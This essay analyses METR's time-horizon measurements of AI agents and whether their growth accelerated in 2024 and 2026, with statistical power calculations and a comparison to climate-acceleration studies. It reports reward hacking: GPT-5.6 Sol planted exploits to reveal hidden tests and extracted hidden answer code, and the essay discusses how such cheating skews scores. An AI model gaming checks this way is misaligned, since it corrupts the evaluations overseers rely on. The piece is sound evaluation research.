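The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends mainly on how METR scores cheating. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets a good score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks its answer. METR uses AI models, keywords and manual checks to search for suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before METR settles their scores.

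METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was treated. The lowest figure must come from counting cheating as failure, and the highest from counting it as success. The middle figure presumably comes from excluding the runs in which the model cheated.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. An agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the run out is fair only if agents cheat equally often on tasks they can and can't solve. If they cheat mostly when they are stuck, leaving out those runs removes mostly failures and makes the estimated horizon too long.

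The choice has such a large effect because the logistic curve is nearly flat for models that solve most of the suite. An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is 4.6 doublings. On a curve with the usual β of about 0.6, the success rate on 11.3-hour tasks would have to rise from 50% to 94% to move the horizon that far. On a curve half as steep, it would only have to rise to 80%.

GPT-5.6 Sol came out about 16 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measured from the earlier model, the three horizons imply doubling times of roughly 140, 80 and 60 days. The slowest is close to the trend since 2023, and the other two are faster than any METR had reported. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

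Even a consistent rule for counting cheating can bias the measured growth rate. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, counting all cheating as failure understates the growth in what agents can do, and counting it as success overstates it. The growth rate is unaffected only if cheating changes every model's horizon by about the same factor.

### METR's November update

By the summer of 2026, METR could not measure the best models without harder tasks. Its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research and development. Its title describes these abilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". The update includes both time horizons and a capability index that METR calls MCI.

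Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. METR had added more open-ended tasks as well as much longer ones.

The human times for the added long tasks are estimates, and measuring them would be expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the human attempts behind TH1 combined.

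Secondary reports give a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) for TH1.1 and TH2 together. That is 3.3 doublings a year, almost twice the rate before 2024. If the figure is right, growth remained fast through most of 2026.

Whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026 depends on whether the fit that gives a 3.6-month doubling time (about 110 days) starts in 2023 or 2024. In January, the doubling time was 131 days when fitted from 2023 and 89 days when fitted from 2024, so the newest models made the trend steeper in the first case and flatter in the second.

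Joining two suites can also change the slope. If METR overestimated the human times in TH2 by a factor of two relative to TH1.1, every horizon measured on TH2 would be one doubling too high, and the series would appear to jump where the suites meet. By the earlier formula for a jump, this would add about 0.3 doublings a year to a series from 2023 if its last fifth comes from TH2, and about 0.5 to a series from 2024 if its last three tenths do. A measured doubling time of 110 days would then be about 120 days without the error in the first series, and about 130 in the second. Underestimating the human times by the same factor would hide a similar amount of growth.

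These errors are too small to bring the estimated growth back down to the old rate. To reduce it from 3.3 doublings a year to 1.7, the mismatch between the suites would have to be about three doublings, or a factor of eight, in the series from 2024, and even larger in the series from 2023.

### Progress on work that is harder to check

The new evaluations also included tasks that require judgement, and AI models did much worse on those. METR asked the models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

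These results measure how good models are at one moment, not how quickly they are improving, so they don't contradict the fast growth in horizons. They do limit what the horizon trend can represent. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models struggle with open-ended tasks.

OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks suggest that fast growth in 2026 wasn't confined to benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On a logistic curve with a β of 0.6, that corresponds to about 1.7 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months.

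### Did growth speed up again in 2026?

METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, published two weeks before the update, suggests a second speed-up. It estimates that progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Infobae reports that the comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025, which is almost the same as the period when METR's horizons supposedly grew faster. If horizons had sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would have fallen from 89 days to about 47.

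Task horizons provide only weak evidence of such a change. The increase from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of 62 days, but it covers only 73 days, and the Opus 4.6 estimate is extremely uncertain. A combined doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) would also be hard to reconcile with a year of 47-day doublings if the fit starts in 2024, because adding that year should have brought the doubling time below 89 days.

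The November update covers public models, while the Anthropic study also used unreleased ones. The study relied on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, and METR warned that the index measures work that is easy to verify and might exaggerate the improvement. METR's range for the true increase was 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

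METR also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent speed-up is a return to normal, which may also be true of the speed-up in 2024.

### A break in 2024, or only fast growth since?

Continued fast growth in 2026 makes it less likely that the faster growth in 2024 and 2025 was a short run of luck. It also counts against a one-off jump, after which growth should have returned to 1.7 doublings a year. But showing that growth changed in 2024 also requires a reliable estimate of the earlier rate, which results for newer models can't improve.

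Longer tasks can't make the estimates for early models much more precise either. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so with a β of 0.6 it should succeed on about 1.4% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. If METR ran it six times on each of 50 such tasks, it should succeed about four times. A slightly better or worse model would get almost the same result.

Old models can also be hard to re-run. When METR (2026) released TH1.1, it explained that some models were no longer publicly available. It left GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of the re-measurement, and these three models provide most of the evidence for the slow rate before 2024.

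## What further data would confirm or refute an acceleration?

The claim of an acceleration combines two questions: whether growth changed pace in 2024 and whether the faster rate will persist. The first depends largely on models released before 2024, so answering it requires better measurements of those models. Several more years of fast growth in new models would answer the second question but add little evidence on the first.

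### Better measurements of old models

The estimate of average growth before 2024 is fairly secure. From GPT-2 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the horizon grew by about 1.7 doublings a year. If the rate had actually been 3 doublings a year, GPT-2's true horizon would have to be about 0.03 seconds instead of 2, which is too short for a person to do anything.

How the growth rate varied within those five years is much less certain. Growth since 2024 may only have returned to its pace before GPT-4, after slowing in 2023.

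The most direct remedy is to run models from before and after 2024 on the same tasks with the same software, instead of joining results from two task suites.

Part of the comparison needs no new runs. Of the 170 tasks in TH1, METR dropped 15 and changed the definitions of another 40, which leaves 115 that are the same in both suites. METR has published its data for both, so anyone could recalculate the horizons on those 115 tasks alone, using one set of human times. But up to 66 of them are single-step SWAA tasks, which may leave only about 49 longer tasks for measuring every model from GPT-4 on.

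OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. METR had already run both on the TH1.1 tasks with its old software, but no one outside OpenAI can now run them with the new software or on TH2. METR doesn't say which other models had been withdrawn. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone can still run it, though it would need a different scaffold to use METR's tools. If OpenAI has kept copies of the withdrawn models, it could give METR access to them.

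Measuring more models from 2022 to 2024 would show whether the lull was general, even if those models never held the record. METR has already tested two from the most important gap, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in the spring of 2024, shortly before GPT-4o. METR's note on modelling assumptions includes curves for both. Neither entered the TH1.1 trend, so neither can have had a horizon above the 3.6 minutes of the November 2023 GPT-4. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o's short horizon was peculiar to that model. The choice of tasks could still explain it, since all three models attempted the same ones.

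Horizons for six models from the year before the first GPT-4 and six from the year after it would probably be enough to test whether growth was fast before its release and slow afterwards. The few horizons METR has measured suggest growth of about 3.2 doublings in the year before and 0.7 a year afterwards. If models scatter around the trend by half a doubling, the standard error of the difference between those rates would be about 0.85 doublings a year, a third of the difference itself.

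Measuring these models also requires more tasks of the right length. TH1.1 has a gap between 30 seconds and about a minute, where GPT-3.5's horizon lies. Filling it would take little work. Timing four people on each of a hundred three-minute tasks, for example, takes 20 hours.

New tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would also show whether difficulty barely changes with task length in that range generally, or only in METR's current tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern. They recommend reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a suite gains longer tasks.

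### New models over a longer span

For the second question, the slope formula gives the amount of data needed. With a scatter (σ) of one doubling, six frontier models spaced evenly over one year give a standard error of 1.2 doublings a year for the slope, and twelve over two years give 0.46. This σ is about twice the scatter among the recent models METR has measured, which leaves some room for errors the formula ignores.

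With six models released over one year, the 95% interval for the growth rate extends about 3.3 doublings a year on either side of the estimate. If the true doubling time were four months, or three doublings a year, a typical interval would run from slightly below zero to more than 6 doublings a year, so it wouldn't rule out zero growth. With twelve models over two years, the interval would run from about 2 to 4, which excludes the old rate of 1.7.

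The next table shows which doubling times could be distinguished using each set of models. The difference must exceed about 2.8 standard errors with six models and about 2.2 with twelve.

| Doubling times | Difference, doublings a year | Six models in one year | Twelve models in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months or 4 months | 1.3 | No (1.1 standard errors) | Yes (2.8) |
| 131 days or 89 days | 1.3 | No (1.1) | Yes (2.9) |
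| 196 days or 131 days | 0.9 | No (0.8) | Not quite (2.0) |
| 196 days or 89 days | 2.2 | No (1.9) | Yes (4.9) |
| 89 days or 47 days | 3.7 | Yes (3.1) | Yes (8.0) |

The first two comparisons need the same amount of data because their differences in growth rate are almost equal, even though they look very different in days. The last row corresponds to the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data. A single year of models could be enough to detect a speed-up that large.

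Even where the table has a "yes", chance could produce a different result. If the true doubling time is four months, data on twelve models over two years would rule out a seven-month doubling time about 70% of the time, while data on six models over one year would do so about 14% of the time.

The precision of a growth-rate estimate depends more on the time span covered than on the number of models. METR would need about 55 record-setting models in a single year to estimate the rate as precisely as it could with twelve over two years. Even if companies released that many, most would be closely related to each other.

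Similar growth rates take much longer to distinguish. Doubling times of four months and 131 days correspond to rates that differ by only 0.2 doublings a year, and with six record-setting models a year it would take almost six years to tell them apart.

A prediction on LessWrong should be easier to test. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Those rates are 3.3 and 1.6 doublings a year, and twelve models over two years would distinguish them clearly. But the two years must follow the start of the slowdown, so if growth slows at the start of 2027, a fitted trend may not show it reliably until the end of 2028.

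### How climate scientists handled the same problem

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute over whether global warming sped up in recent decades. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) calculated how large a speed-up would have to be to be detectable. In HadCRUT, one of the four records of average surface temperature they used, they searched the years from 1970 to 2023 for the hinge where the slope change was largest relative to its standard error. They set the threshold for a real change by simulation, much as Jaffe and Sherburn did, using 100,000 series with steady warming and correlated noise, so that a warm year tended to make the next one slightly warmer. Then they calculated how much faster warming would have to be after the hinge to reach the threshold.

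The largest change came in 2012, when the warming rate rose 53%, from 0.019 °C to 0.029 °C a year. That increase was 1.53 standard errors, below the threshold of 3.11. To reach the threshold, the later rate would have had to be 0.039 °C a year, about twice the earlier rate. Beaulieu and colleagues concluded that a speed-up of less than 55% could not be detected in 2024 in any of the four records.

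The smallest detectable change in the rate of warming depends heavily on how much data comes after the break. For a break in 2010, it was 84% with data to 2024, but it should fall to 58% by 2030 and 39% by 2040. For a break in 2015, with only nine years of data after it, warming would have had to speed up by 133% to be detectable.

METR's data allow a rough version of the same calculation. For the nine TH1.1 models since 2024, the standard error of the slope change, allowing for correlated errors, is about 0.5 to 0.6 doublings a year. If the break date is fixed in advance, the smallest detectable change is then about 1.2 doublings a year. Searching for the date raised the climate threshold by about 55%, from 2.01 to 3.11, and the same increase here would raise the smallest detectable change to about 1.9. The TH1 estimates of 1.1 to 1.7 are close to the threshold for a fixed date and below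 the threshold for a searched date. The combined series' estimate of 2.7 is above both.

The climate dispute also shows an alternative to waiting for more data. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and changes in the sun from the temperature record and found a significant acceleration. They otherwise used the same statistical method as Beaulieu, according to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) considers their methods generally sound, but notes that the unadjusted temperatures still show no detectable acceleration and that the tests don't account for uncertainty in the adjustments.

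Horizon data also contain known noise, including changes of task suite and errors in human completion times. Reducing this noise would make smaller changes in the growth rate detectable without data from new models, as long as the analysis carries the uncertainty of each correction through to the final interval.

### Timing people on long tasks

A longer span also means measuring horizons of days or weeks, where human completion times are least reliable. Alexander Barry's figures for METR imply that a researcher's estimate is typically off by a factor of 2.9, one successful timed attempt by 2.2, and the average of four by 1.5. Replacing an estimate with one timed attempt would therefore reduce the error only modestly, and averaging four would reduce it much more.

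The bigger danger for the slope is an error common to all the estimates for long tasks. METR could measure this error by timing two successful attempts at each of ten randomly chosen long tasks, which would give the average bias of its estimates with a standard error of about half a doubling. The choice has to be random because the timed tasks in TH1.1 are ones that people chose to attempt and managed to finish.

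METR should also assign people to tasks at random. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that stronger engineers got the harder tasks, and found that an error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. If such an error affected only the tasks that decide the newest models' horizons, it would distort the estimated growth rate over two years by about 0.6 doublings a year, almost half the difference between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time.

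### A frozen suite

METR would have to keep the same tasks, software and scoring throughout the test period, which is hard when horizons grow fast. A 16-hour horizon that doubled every four months would reach about 1,000 hours in two years, or six months of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 170 hours, or one month. To measure both outcomes, the suite would need to include tasks of half a year or more from the start.

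If that is too expensive, METR could add longer tasks partway through and run both weak and strong models on the old and new suites. Weak models are needed because the change to TH1.1 lowered short horizons and raised long ones. TH2 already has longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people. METR could also track the 80% horizon, which is four to six times shorter and would stay within a suite's range about nine months longer at a four-month doubling time, but failures on easy tasks and errors in human times distort that horizon too.

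A fixed sample of real work would help show how widely the fast growth applies. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. On a logistic curve with a β of 0.6, that is about 2.1 doublings of the task horizon in seven months. But researchers may give newer models different work. OpenAI could instead have every new model attempt the same completed projects, including badly specified ones. This would also test Naam's complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks.

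### Rules fixed in advance

Fixing the break date lowered the threshold by about a third in the climate data. For AI models released at a steady rate, extending the period after the break by about a third would lower the threshold by a similar amount.

Researchers can no longer choose a 2024 break date without having seen METR's current horizons, but they could still commit to 1 January 2024 now and test it on new runs of old models with new tasks. The test would be partly independent, because the errors from tasks and runs would be new, but the luck in which models companies released before and after that date would be the same.

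METR would also have to decide beforehand which models count. A good rule would include every flagship release from a fixed list of companies, whether or not it sets a record. METR should also decide how to treat unreleased models. Infobae reports that Anthropic estimated its speed-up at 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included models that weren't yet public.

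Future measurements also need a fixed rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR believes the wording of its prompts can affect how often models cheat, so the prompts should stay fixed too.

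Finally, the confidence interval for the slope change should reflect the chance involved in which models and tasks were included. Each round of the bootstrap would draw models, keeping closely related ones together, and then draw one set of tasks for all of them. It would recalculate every horizon, fit the slopes before and after the break, and record the difference. METR's intervals for single horizons use a separate draw of tasks for each model, which doesn't preserve the errors that models share. The bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of models, because with only six, a draw contains about four different ones on average.

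### What different findings would mean

Most findings would provide much stronger evidence on one of the two questions than on the other. These are judgements of how strong the evidence from each finding would be.

| Finding | Was there a break in 2024? | Does the faster rate persist? |
|---|---|---|
| On one suite, models from 2019 to 2023 improve steadily at 1.4 to 1.7 doublings a year, and later ones at 3 or more | Strongly for | Little effect |
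| More models from 2022 and 2023 show fast growth up to GPT-4 and then a lull | Strongly against a new, faster pace, because 2024 would be a recovery | Little effect |
| New runs of old and new models on new tasks show a clear slope change at a date fixed in advance | Strongly for, though luck in the choice of models remains | Little effect |
| A smooth curve predicts new results clearly better than two straight lines | Moderately against a sudden break, but for a gradual speed-up | Moderately for |
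| Six new frontier models in one year grow at either 1.7 or 3 doublings a year | Almost no effect | Weak evidence either way |
| Twelve new frontier models over two years, on one suite, grow at 3 or more doublings a year | Weakly for, since a one-off jump becomes less likely | Strongly for |
| The same twelve models grow at about 1.7 doublings a year | Weakly against a lasting change, but compatible with a jump | Strongly against |
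| People finish the longest tasks in half the estimated time | Almost no effect | Moderately against, if only the newest horizons fall |
| Horizons keep growing fast, but success on a frozen sample of real research work barely improves | Little effect | Strongly against for research work, little effect for METR's kind of task |
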